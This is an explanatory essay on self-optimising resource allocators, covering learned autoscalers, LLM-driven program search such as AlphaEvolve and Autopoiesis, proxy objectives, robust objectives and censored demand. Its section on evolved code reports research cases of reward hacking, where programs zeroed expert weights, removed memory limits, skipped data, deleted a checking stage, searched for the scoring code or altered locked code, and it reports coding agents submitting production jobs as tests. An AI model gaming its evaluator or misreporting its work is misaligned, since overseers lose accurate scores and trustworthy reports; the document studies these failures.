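That trial happened to go well. If the allocator had left 120 servers running, the service would have been 10 servers short and the reward would have been −90. If the forecast then stayed at 140, the update would have lowered the entry for leaving the number alone from −58 to about −66. This is useful information, but getting it would have meant slow or failed requests for the service's users.

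The allocator also learns very little from one trial. With α = 0.1, an entry's initial guess still carries 90% of the weight after one update, and it takes 22 updates for that share to fall below 10%. If this state comes up once an evening, 22 trials of each of the three actions take 66 evenings. On 22 of those evenings, the allocator would remove 20 servers just before a surge, leaving the service 30 short. Practical methods run fewer trials of actions that look bad, but they then learn about those actions more slowly, and demand patterns may change before they finish.

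The allocator can calculate the results of some of these trials instead of running them. After recording demand of 130, it can calculate what 100, 120 or 140 servers would have cost, as Autopilot does with its limits. It needs live trials only when nobody can calculate how the allocation affects the result. For example, an overloaded service may become so slow that some users give up and others send every request twice.

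An allocator can also create gaps in its own records. EvoAlloc, a system by Dai and colleagues, decides which candidates get a resource-intensive test in an automated search for better computer programs. A candidate it rejects never gets a score, so a strategy that wrongly rejects good candidates would produce no evidence of its mistakes. EvoAlloc therefore fully tests a random 30% of the candidates it would have rejected. This is acceptable when a wrong guess wastes only a test run, but a hospital could hardly postpone operations at random to find out which patients come to harm.

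Researchers therefore usually do most of the training in a simulator. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao et al., 2019) describes a well-known early example, Decima, which used a neural network to decide which part of which data-processing job to run next. After being trained in simulation, Decima ran on a cluster of 25 machines and reduced the average time to complete a job by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

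### A learned autoscaler with a forecast

*NimbusGuard* (Wanigasooriya and Ekanayake, 2026) combines a learned rule with a forecast in an autoscaler for Kubernetes. One neural network forecasts memory use 15 seconds ahead from the previous five minutes of data. A second, called a deep Q-network, replaces the Q-learning table, which would be impractically large for measurements that vary continuously. It takes the forecast, current memory and processor use, and the number of copies of the program running, then adds one copy, removes one or does nothing.

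NimbusGuard is designed to learn while it runs. It starts with a pretrained network and calculates a new reward after each action to refine its scaling rule. The reward is highest when processor use is near 70% and memory use is near 80%, both now and in the forecast. It adds bonuses for appropriate scaling and penalties for waste and rapid reversals. A separate check limits the number of copies and how quickly that number may change.

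Wanigasooriya and Ekanayake tested it on one MacBook Pro against two autoscalers that react to current measurements, the standard Kubernetes one and an extension called KEDA. Each received the same 220 requests in four phases, including a gradual rise, a peak and a quiet period.

| | NimbusGuard | Standard autoscaler | KEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to scale | 60 seconds | 300 seconds | 90 seconds |
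| Average copies running | 5.44 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Most copies running | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Scaling actions | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Wanigasooriya and Ekanayake claim that NimbusGuard improves performance and cost efficiency, but their results don't support the claim about cost efficiency and provide little evidence about performance. NimbusGuard ran 78% more copies than the standard autoscaler, and the published results include neither response times nor failed requests. The learned rule scaled sooner and used more capacity, but the standard autoscaler might have done the same with a lower threshold. The forecast also covers a very short period for a system that took about 60 seconds to scale.

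Wanigasooriya and Ekanayake attribute the aggressive scaling to their own settings, mainly a weight of 0.7 on the forecast and a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount factor, a reward 100 decisions later counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. A person therefore still decides how much to spend on avoiding shortages when defining the reward. But that person can't easily tell from the settings how many copies the learned rule will run.

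### Rewriting the program

A learned rule can use only the observations and actions that people listed for it. A system that writes its own program can add new calculations, and since about 2023 researchers have used language models to do this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents*, apply the method to virtual machines, the software computers that cloud customers rent and that the provider has to fit onto physical machines. The basic loop has five steps:

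1. People write a simple first program and a test that gives any program a score.
2. A language model receives a description of the task and the code of the best programs so far, and writes a new program that is supposed to improve on them.
3. The test runs the new program and scores it.
4. The highest-scoring programs, old and new, go into the next round.
5. The loop repeats until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out.

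Wu and colleagues test programs on requests taken from a record of about 125,000 that Huawei Cloud received over a year. A program earns one point for each virtual machine it places, and the run ends when it can't fit one.

The language model's parameters stay the same throughout this loop, and progress accumulates in the stock of programs. The model can even get the problem wrong, provided that some of its suggestions score well. How good the result is therefore depends heavily on the test, and a program can also win by exploiting a flaw in the test.

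### AlphaEvolve and Google's Borg scheduler

The main example from production is AlphaEvolve, a system of this kind that uses a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce better ones. Google used it to improve Borg, the software that assigns programs to machines in its data centres. Borg gives each machine a priority when it places a program. Poor priorities can leave capacity unusable, because a machine with no free memory can't take another program even if half its processors are idle.

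*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026), a survey of such systems, reports that AlphaEvolve developed the new priority rule in a simulator built from snapshots of past workloads, and that Google then deployed it across the whole fleet. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be the capacity of 7,000. Outsiders can't easily check the 0.7% figure, but a gain of this size is plausible for a scheduler that was already good.

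Google DeepMind describes the rule as simple and its code as readable, which makes it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can read such a rule before it controls anything, but would learn very little from reading the weights of a Q-network. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in its announcement who approved the rule or whether Google deployed it to the fleet in stages. But the search took place in a simulator and deployment was a separate step, so Borg has been running a machine-written program without rewriting it as it runs.

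### Autopoiesis and rewriting during operation

*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) connects the search directly to the running system. Autopoiesis allocates graphics processors (GPUs) among language models that are answering requests. Its strategy consists of two functions, one that determines when to rearrange the cluster and one that produces the new arrangement.

Rearranging has two costs. While the second function is working, the cluster runs on an outdated plan, and while models move between processors, part of the capacity is unavailable. The objective is to minimise the total time needed to work through a stretch of traffic. After the initial set-up, each rearrangement adds

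*t*(outdated plan) + *t*(moving) + *t*(new plan)

to that total. More frequent rearrangement keeps the plan current but incurs the first two costs more often.

Autopoiesis rewrites its strategy while it continues to serve requests. It records recent requests and available processors, and sends a copy of the record to a separate process. There, a language model rewrites the two functions, and a simulator replays the recent traffic with each new version. The language model then receives a breakdown of the time each version took. In one example, the existing program rearranged the cluster twice and took 44.8 seconds in total. A version that rearranged it five times took 33.5 seconds, and one that rearranged it once took 50.0 seconds. The language model can infer that quick, frequent rearrangements suit this traffic. When a new version performs better than the current one, the process saves it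 to a shared location, and the live system loads it the next time it checks conditions.

Jiang and colleagues do not describe any human review of the new code. The protections are the score from the simulator and time limits that stop programs from running indefinitely. In tests on mixed hardware, a search took less than ten minutes, and usually much less when it started from the previous round's best programs. At ten minutes a round, a reviewer could face 144 new programs a day.

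They compared Autopoiesis with three systems whose strategies people had written, using two traffic records for each comparison.

| Cluster | Compared with | Average reduction in total time | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 identical GPUs | DistServe | 27% | 31% |
| 64 GPUs of four types | HexGen | 30% | 33% |
| 24 to 64 GPUs, with the number changing | SpotServe | 44% | 53% |

These large gains combine the benefit of better programs with the benefit of changing programs as conditions change. Jiang and colleagues could have separated the two by freezing the best evolved program and comparing it with the full system, but they don't report such a test. For the SpotServe result, the published schedule of changes in cluster size covers only 120 seconds, while a search from scratch took several minutes in the tests on mixed hardware, so some of the 44% may come from programs that the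 system had evolved beforehand.

Jiang and colleagues show that one setting doesn't suit all traffic. On a short record of traffic, a strategy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of throughput because it handled bursts badly, and one tuned for bursts lost 35% because it handled steady periods badly. They argue that nobody can prepare a strategy for every combination of traffic and hardware in advance, so the system has to keep writing new ones.

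A fixed program can contain several rules and switch between them. Wu and colleagues' system, MiCo, divides past requests into periods with similar traffic, and a language model writes rules for each period. MiCo then removes redundant rules and has the language model write a program that picks a rule based on recent requests. This program outperformed standard packing rules and schedulers based on reinforcement learning. Its strategy stays the same even as its behaviour changes with the traffic, so engineers could inspect and test the whole program before release.

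Live rewriting has an advantage in conditions nobody prepared for. Nobody seems to have measured how often such conditions arise, or how much performance a good switching program loses in them. Until somebody does, the switching program looks like the better choice for most operators, because they can check it before it runs.

### Simulated and production evidence

In their survey, Shen and colleagues list 14 systems in which a language model helps decide how AI training and serving workloads use a cluster. Eight of these systems used a simulator, at least partly, to try out or check their proposals. Only AlphaEvolve is reported to have been deployed in production. Shen and colleagues conclude that the evidence in this area is recent and relies largely on simulation.

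The largest gains come from simulators and offline tests. In one test, an evolved program for balancing work between processors ran in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6, about five times as fast. On real clusters, most new systems achieved between 1.02 and 1.79 times the performance of the system they replaced. The upper figure comes from Autopoiesis, which finished in 44% less time than SpotServe, making it about 1.79 times as fast.

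The difference between simulated and real results probably has causes other than simulators that overstate gains. Shen and colleagues describe SchedMate, which adds language models to existing schedulers and whose simulator differed from measurements on a physical cluster by less than 3.7%. The real clusters also differ from the simulated ones in scale, workload and the quality of the system being replaced. A weak existing system leaves more room for improvement. Scale matters too, because 0.7% of Google's fleet is worth far more than a large gain on four processors.

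The survey also gives evidence that the scoring method matters more than the language model. The Primus Tuning Agent searches for good ways to divide a training job among processors. Using crude performance estimates, the agent found settings with a projected gain of 2.3%. An ordinary program that tried all 530 candidate settings using the same estimates found a projected gain of 8.6%. Replacing these with estimates based on real measurements raised the agent's projected throughput by 36%.

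The searches are quick and inexpensive. They took between minutes and five hours in the systems that report search times, and in one group of case studies the language models cost at most $20 per problem. Building a good simulator is an additional expense and can be difficult. Once an operator has one, producing another program takes little time or money, and most of the remaining work is checking whether the program is safe to use.

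### Changing the goal

An allocator can rewrite its whole program and still have the same goal. EvoAlloc shows this clearly. Its strategy is a set of instructions in English, which a language model follows when deciding what to test and revises as results come in. EvoAlloc compares each revision with the current version on candidates that the two would treat differently. It prefers the version that misses fewer record-breaking programs, then the one that needs fewer full tests, and then the one that needs fewer partial tests. The instructions change during a run, but this order of preference doesn't. (The comparison ends after only two disagreements for which a full result is available, so the better version may sometimes lose.)

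An allocator changes its goal if it alters the standard by which it keeps or rejects its own changes, or a limit that people have placed on it, without a person deciding to do so. For example, it would be a goal change if an operator had capped a service at 200 servers and the allocator raised the cap to 300 on its own. Changes to the limits that the allocator sets for others don't count. Autopilot changes the memory limits of programs all day, but those limits are its allocations.

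Penalty weights are the hardest case, because the same adjustment can belong to the strategy or to the goal. Suppose the operator of the web service wants to handle 99.9% of the work at the lowest cost, which allows an average of 0.1 missing servers. The allocator starts with a penalty *w* of 9 for a missing server, compared with 1 for an idle one, and adjusts it after each period:

new *w* = *w* + η × (average number of missing servers − 0.1).

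Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the adjustment. At a penalty of 9, the shortage averages 0.95 servers, so the penalty rises. It stops rising at about 70, with 144 servers reserved, which matches the earlier calculation for a 99.9% target. This is re-estimation because the allocator has only found the penalty needed to meet the same 99.9% target.

Suppose there is no such target, and the operator chose 9 to 1 as a judgement of how much a shortage matters. The average cost at 126 servers is 9 × 0.95 + 27, or about 36. If the allocator may choose its own penalty to lower this figure, it can reduce the penalty from 9 to 1 and reserve 100 servers. On average, 8 servers are then missing and 8 are idle, so the measured cost falls to 16, but the cost under the operator's original penalty rises to 9 × 8 + 8 = 80. This is a goal change, because the allocator has altered its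 measure of success and has no higher measure that would lead it to reverse the change.

The weights in NimbusGuard also change with the load and the forecast's confidence level. For example, the forecast may count for more when load is high and the forecast is reliable. But the designers wrote the rule that sets these weights, and the system has no means of rewriting it. The full reward, which includes that rule, therefore stays the same from one day to the next.

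In one Autopoiesis case study, the language model rewrote a scheduler that minimised the time taken by the slowest of several models. The new code also favoured shortening the times of larger models, giving each model's time a weight of 0.05 × (1 + 0.5*z*), where *z* rises with the model's size. Jiang and colleagues present this preference as a way to choose between plans in which the slowest model takes equally long. But if the scheduler simply adds the two parts together, the preference can also make it choose a plan in which the slowest model takes longer. With made-up times for three models and *z* running from 1 to 3, the scores would be as follows (lower is better).

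| Plan | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Slowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 78.0 |
| B | 61 seconds | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 61 seconds | 77.2 |

The scheduler would choose plan B, although the slowest model takes a second longer under that plan. Users of the small model would wait slightly longer so that users of the large one could wait less, without any person having made that choice.

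This is still a change of strategy. People required the new scheduler to produce plans about as good as the old one's in less time. It took 9 seconds instead of 120, and its plans were less than 3% worse. It would have failed this test if favouring large models had made its plans much worse. But the test may not reassure users of the small model, because it measures overall performance and doesn't show who is waiting longer.

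There seems to be no documented case of an allocator changing its own goal in service, but such a change can be technically easy. Jiang and colleagues explain that people could make Autopoiesis minimise slow responses instead of total time by changing only the part of the simulator that calculates the score. The language model rewrites only the two scheduling functions, so the goal stays fixed as long as only people can alter the scoring code.

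Operators sometimes cannot tell from the allocations alone whether a goal has changed. If the web service's reservation rises from 126 servers to 144, the forecast errors may have grown from 20 to about 34. The allocator might also have raised its penalty to meet an existing 99.9% target, or something may have changed the target itself. The reservation is 144 servers in all three cases, so operators need a record of what changed inside the allocator to identify the cause.

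## When the measured objective is not the intended one

An operator wants satisfied users at a reasonable price, but an allocator needs a number it can calculate every few minutes, so its designers choose something like average response time plus the cost of servers. This number is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal people care about. An allocator can improve its proxy without advancing the goal, and sometimes it does so in ways that work against the goal.

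### Average latency on the web service

Suppose the web service receives 5,000 requests a second. It answers 99% of them in 100 milliseconds, but the other 1% take 5,000 milliseconds, perhaps because they come from customers with very large accounts. The average is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 149 milliseconds. The operator's objective counts only the average latency of the requests that the service answers.

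| Strategy | Requests refused per second | Average latency of answered requests | Average if a refusal counts as 10,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 149 ms | 149 ms |
| Add servers, so that slow requests take 1,000 ms | 0 | 109 ms | 109 ms |
| Refuse the slowest 1% | 50 | 100 ms | 199 ms |

Refusing the slow requests scores better than speeding them up, although it leaves 180,000 requests an hour unanswered, mostly from the same customers. Adding server costs to the objective increases refusal's advantage. If server time is proportional to latency, the slow 1% of requests use about a third of it (50 of the 149 milliseconds), so refusing them also cuts server costs by about a third.

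A service-level objective can have the same flaw. Suppose the target is to answer 99.9% of requests within 200 milliseconds, and the service manages 99% before the refusals. Afterwards, it answers every remaining request in time and appears to meet the target, but its rate is still 99% when measured against all requests received.

Counting refusals in the objective fixes this, but someone has to decide how many milliseconds each one counts as. If a refusal counts as less than 5,000 milliseconds, the allocator still scores better by refusing a request than by answering it slowly.

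Whether an allocator would find this strategy depends on what it can change. An allocator that only sets the number of servers cannot refuse requests directly, but it could get a similar result by running too few servers if requests that time out also drop out of the average. If the allocator can rewrite its own program, it could add a refusal rule in a few lines of code.

### The argument and its weak points

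The general argument behind this example has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An allocator optimises a proxy.
2. The proxy and the goal agree only under the conditions in which people chose the proxy.
3. Stronger optimisation, and changes that an allocator makes to its own strategy, lead to conditions outside those.
4. Gains on the proxy can therefore come at the goal's expense.

Cost is a close proxy for what an operator wants, since the operator pays the server bill. Latency matters directly to users, but an allocator has to reduce millions of response times to a single figure, and the example shows how much information this can lose. Automatically written strategies add another proxy, because a search usually scores them on a simulator or recorded traffic. Shen and colleagues point out that a strategy that scores well in these tests may still break a requirement or cost more once an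 operator deploys it. The measured objective therefore seems to differ from the intended one in nearly every allocator, but the gap may be tiny for one that only tries to use fewer machines.

Some proxies keep working in new conditions because they measure something that directly causes the harm, so the claim that proxy and goal agree only under the original conditions is too strong. For example, when no server is available to handle a request, the user goes without service whether demand is low or high. A proxy that is only correlated with the goal is less dependable, and it may already fail for some people under the original conditions, as the health-care case below shows.

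Many self-optimising allocators also can't change their behaviour enough for the third premise to apply. Re-estimating σ changes only the size of a buffer, and Autopilot chooses among models that engineers wrote. Even a powerful search doesn't have to produce a strange result. AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg, for example, was short and readable. The premise is most convincing for systems that can rewrite their own programs.

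An operator needs to know when harm is likely, not only that it can happen. Suppose a search tries many programs, and each program's score is its true value plus an independent error. If the true values and the errors follow bell curves with the same spread, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical program is error. The operator gets half the improvement it expected, but it is still better off, and a longer search still helps. But a loophole in the scoring can add more to a score than any real improvement could, and the more programs a search tries, the more likely it is that the winner exploits one.

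### Health care allocated by predicted cost

The best-documented harm from using a proxy to allocate resources came from software that did not optimise itself. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they buy software to rank patients. In the 2010s the usual software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their future care. *Augmentation or erosion*, a later review, cites industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

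*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk entered the programme by default. The software prompted a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th. It did not use race as an input. The researchers compared its scores with the actual health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

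Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients the software rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified for extra help, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

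The software predicted cost, as its designers intended. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Healthcare Dive gives the average difference as $1,801 a year. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost.

To measure the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

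| What the predictor was trained on | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three looked reasonable by ordinary measures of accuracy, and a hospital could have defended any of them. Yet choosing one over another could nearly double the share of Black patients in the group that would get help.

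The doctors' decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of predicted risk, at the rate doctors enrolled them, would have made that share 18.3%. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they and the manufacturer planned to include such improvements in a future version, but there seems to be no public account of whether that happened.

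*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication partly addresses this concern, but it covers the same product. Later researchers have used the case to develop ways to find such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could identify the least biased of the three targets from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

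Judging by this history, the second premise seems to overstate how reliable proxies are. Nobody pushed the software into unusual conditions. Cost looked like a good target because it rose with illness across the whole population, and the mismatch between cost and illness appeared only when somebody compared groups of patients.

### Evolved code that exploited its evaluator

Direct evidence for the third premise comes from systems in which a language model rewrites scheduling code and an evaluator scores each version. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program gets a high score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran such searches on ten problems in computer systems and met it repeatedly:

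- One task was to spread the parts of a large language model, known as experts, evenly over several processors. A program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight at all.
- In a task about placing models on processors, a program removed the limit on memory and carried on past the error that this caused.
- In a data-transfer task, a program cut costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. The honest programs did not improve on the best published method.
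- A team of language-model agents lost points for several kinds of failure, including failures in checking its work. The search removed the checking stage. The share of programming tasks that the team completed then fell from 53% to 30%.

The last case is the clearest example of a proxy improving at the goal's expense, because Cheng and colleagues measured both.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports similar cases on the same data-transfer task with a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Legitimate programs scored about 0.01 at most, while programs that exploited the evaluator typically scored above 0.015. One of the exploiting programs looked for the scoring code while running and tried to use it to compare possible answers before submitting one. The researchers noticed this by reading the programs, and then discarded every score above 0.015. That cap is crude, since it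 would also discard a real breakthrough and miss an exploit with a modest score.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an automated search for rules that decide what a language model discards when its working memory is full. The evaluator did not check that the amount a program kept matched the memory budget, and the search found a program that exploited this gap. The researchers added the check and reran the tests. In another run, the top-scoring program had benefited from a change to code that was supposed to be locked, so they discarded its score and reported an earlier program.

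*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. A language model that reviewed each experiment before it started caught many common loopholes, but new ones still emerged during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that high-scoring programs become the starting point for new ones, so a useless trick with an inflated score can spread through the whole population.

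All of these exploits occurred in research, and none is reported to have reached a live service. But they show that searches find loopholes their designers missed, and that someone often had to read the code to notice them.

A program can also do badly without exploiting anything, because it fits the recorded traffic too closely. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, built a tool that looks for valid workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written one it replaced. Across 30 evolved programs, it found 49 distinct weaknesses:

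| Weakness | Number found |
|---|---|
| Much slower to run | 25 |
| Much more memory used | 11 |
| Crash or invalid result | 7 |
| Worse solution | 6 |

A 45-line human-written program placed models on processors in a single pass. Two evolved replacements scored better on the original tests, which did not count running time. One had 456 lines and tried many arrangements. The other had only 66 lines but compared every processor with all the others for each model. With 100 models and 100 processors, that takes about a million comparisons instead of 10,000. In a live allocator, the cluster would keep using an outdated plan while either replacement computed a new one.

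The tool searches for bad cases, so its count shows that they exist but not how often an operator would meet one. Cheng and colleagues warn that evolving a strategy on a narrow set of traces harms its performance on new ones, but their evidence of overfitting is also weaker than this warning suggests. When they used only 3% of the training data to evolve a strategy for buying cheap cloud capacity, its savings followed much the same pattern as those of a strategy evolved on all the data.

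### Writing robustness into the objective

If a search exploits whatever its score leaves out, one remedy is to score candidates on their bad days as well as their average. Suppose a new strategy for the web service cuts the daily cost by 10 units on 95 days out of 100 and raises it by 100 units on the other five. On average, it saves 4.5 units a day. The 95th percentile is a saving of 10 units, since that is the result on the 95th day when the days are ranked from best to worst. Of the three measures, only the average over the worst 5% of days, an increase of 100 units, shows the problem.

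Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, use this last measure, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). They run the old rule *H* and the new rule *H*′ on the same workload, subtract the cost of *H* from the cost of *H*′, and average the worst 5% of the differences. If that average is negative, the new rule must also have a lower average cost overall, because the average of the worst 5% can't be lower than the average of all cases.

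A negative result also gives a guarantee about the best possible cost, *OPT*, which nobody can calculate without knowing future demand. The new rule's distance from the optimum is the old rule's distance plus the difference between the two rules. The worst-5% average of a sum is never larger than the sum of the two worst-5% averages, so

CVaR(*H*′ − *OPT*) ≤ CVaR(*H* − *OPT*) + CVaR(*H*′ − *H*).

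If the last term is below zero, the new rule's worst shortfalls are smaller on average than the old one's.

Karimi and colleagues tested several objectives on a problem based on records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Requests to a language model arrive one at a time, and a rule must accept or reject each one before the number of later requests is known. They compared the results with those of first come, first served.

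| What the search optimised | Average gain | Request streams that did worse | Average change on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average difference, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

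The rules that did best on average rejected low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. This worked on long streams, but on short ones the better requests never came and capacity went unused. Training on difficult streams didn't help, because large gains elsewhere still outweighed the losses. The worst-5% objective produced rules that limited how long they reserved capacity for better requests.

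The robust objective did help here, though it reduced the average gain by more than half. But when the task was to pack virtual machines onto as few physical ones as possible, the same objective gave a 14% larger average gain than optimising the average did. When Zhou and colleagues fed the weaknesses from their tool back into a search, the selected programs avoided those weaknesses, but the claimed improvements also shrank. In some cases the best robust program was close to the original human one.

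After each search, Karimi and colleagues tested the chosen rule on about 28,000 new workloads. They certified it only if they were 99% confident that its average over the worst 5% of them was below zero. Of 35 searches on seven problems, 24 produced a rule that passed. On one packing problem, none of the five searches did, although every search had used the robust objective. An operator who skipped the final test would have had no warning that these rules fell short.

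The certificate holds only for workloads like those in the test, only for the cost the researchers measured, and only in comparison with the old rule. On a server-placement problem, many generated rules exceeded their runtime limit on new workloads, because the search had rejected slow candidates only during training.

A wrong objective can easily pass this test. In the web service, refusing the slowest 1% of requests lowers average latency from 149 to 100 milliseconds. If traffic is similar every day, the average falls every day, so the worst 5% of days also improve and the strategy passes. The bad outcomes fall on particular customers, so comparing days does not reveal them. Likewise, a hospital could certify that its software predicts cost reliably in the hardest cases and still pass over the sickest patients. Robust objectives protect against bad conditions that a search might otherwise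 ignore, but people still have to choose the right thing to measure.

### Users who misreport what they need

Measurements can also be misleading when they come from people who want resources. Google's engineers asked for far more memory than their programs used, and the quantile rule explains why. Suppose a program needs 100 units of memory on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and its owner thinks a missing unit is 99 times as bad as an unused one. The owner should request the 99% quantile, or 147 units. If the charge for unused memory is ten times lower, the ratio becomes 990 to 1 and the best request rises to about 162. The owner can make that request honestly, but an allocator that treats 162 as a forecast of demand will reserve far too much.

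The allocation system could learn to discount requests. If users typically need 100 units of memory for every 162 they ask for, it might grant 62% of each request. An owner who still wants 162 units then has to ask for about 262, and a newcomer who asks for only the 100 they need gets 62. Charging more for unused memory is a better remedy because it changes how much the owner wants to request.

AI agents now make such requests too. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) examines a shared cluster at Harvard from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Users must state in advance how many processors and how much memory and time each job needs. Some use coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit jobs. Agent users were 19.5% of those observed but submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

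The cluster reserves some machines for short tests and gives those jobs faster service. Zheng and colleagues observed agents running full production work on these machines, which is a form of misreporting because sending a job there amounts to saying that it is a test. Agents also sent 1.07% of their jobs there, compared with 0.29% for people, but this difference is weaker evidence of misreporting. Agents work by trial and error and may run more real tests, and the people who use agents may do different kinds of work from those who don't.

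This can become a problem even if agents have no plan to deceive anybody, because they only need to keep doing whatever gets a job through. After a job ran out of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. Keeping what works makes their requests more accurate when the scheduler rewards accuracy. If it rewards short jobs, the same habit could lead agents to split a long computation into five-minute pieces, saving their progress after each one. Zheng and colleagues raise this as a hypothetical risk and haven't observed it.

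An allocator can measure use, as Autopilot does, instead of relying on requests. Users then have no request to overstate, but someone who wanted to keep a large reservation could still run pointless work to justify it.

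## How allocation changes the demand it forecasts

Most forecasting methods assume that demand doesn't depend on what the forecaster does. An allocator can break this assumption in three ways. First, its records may leave out demand it failed to serve, so it underestimates demand even though demand hasn't changed. Second, its forecasts may change what people do. Third, its corrections may make capacity swing up and down, or keep a service overloaded, even though users want no more than before. People often call all three "feedback", but they have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

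### Hidden demand

Suppose the web service needs 80 servers on half of all days and 120 on the other half. Once a month, the allocator sets capacity to the average number of servers in use the month before. Capacity starts at 100. On busy days the service can use only 100 servers, so the recorded average is 90, which becomes the next month's capacity.

| Month | Capacity | Recorded use, quiet days | Recorded use, busy days | Recorded average | True average demand |
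|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 100 |
| 3 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 82.5 | 80 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 100 |

Suppose a service receives 80 units of work on half its days and 120 on the other half, and a system sets its capacity each month to the previous month's average recorded use. Recorded use leaves out the work the service turns away, so once capacity *C* is below 120, busy days are recorded as *C* and the next month's capacity is (80 + *C*)/2. The gap between capacity and 80 therefore halves each month. Eventually the service turns away about a third of the work on every busy day, but the forecast looks perfect because recorded use is about 80 every day.

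The allocator records the smaller of demand and capacity, so a record equal to capacity shows only that demand was at least that high. Statisticians call such records *censored*. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) includes this censoring in a model of launching AI products. A firm has little history for a new product, and the capacity it assigns at launch limits what it can learn about demand.

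Airlines provided an early example. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe an airline that reserves seats for high-fare passengers on the basis of past high-fare sales. Some of those passengers bought a cheap ticket because one was available, so the sales figures understate how many would have paid more. The airline then reserves fewer seats and sells more cheap tickets, which lowers high-fare sales again. (Here the missing demand isn't turned away. It turns up in the records as demand for something else.)

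*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reports the same decline in stock levels when a standard forecasting method ignores shortages. It calls the result unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in and correct the forecast. People are less likely to make that correction in an allocator like Meta's, which makes hundreds of thousands of forecasts an hour.

A safety buffer weakens the effect without removing it. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 servers and a standard deviation of 20, and the allocator reserves the recorded average plus 1.28 recorded standard deviations. It starts at the correct level of 126 servers, which covers demand 90% of the time. Because the records cut off the highest peaks, the recorded average and standard deviation are both a little low. The reservation drifts down to about 121 servers, which covers demand 85% of the time, whereas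 without a buffer it would keep falling.

### Recovering the missing demand

The simplest remedy is to count refused requests as well as served ones. A cloud service can often do this, whereas a shop can't count the customers who saw an empty shelf and left. But the count may be too high, because a user who gets an error tends to try again, and each attempt is counted as new demand.

If nobody counts refusals, the operator can still record the capacity limit next to each measurement of use. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, can then correct some of the error. Suppose an operator has ten days of records, eight with a capacity of 100 and two with 130. Use was 80 on five days, 100 on four days (all at the limit) and 120 on one. A plain average puts demand at 92. The estimator treats the four capped days as "100 or more" and moves their weight to the higher values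 seen on other days. The only such value is 120, so it estimates that demand is 80 on half of all days and 120 on the other half. This is correct, but the upper half of the estimate depends on one day.

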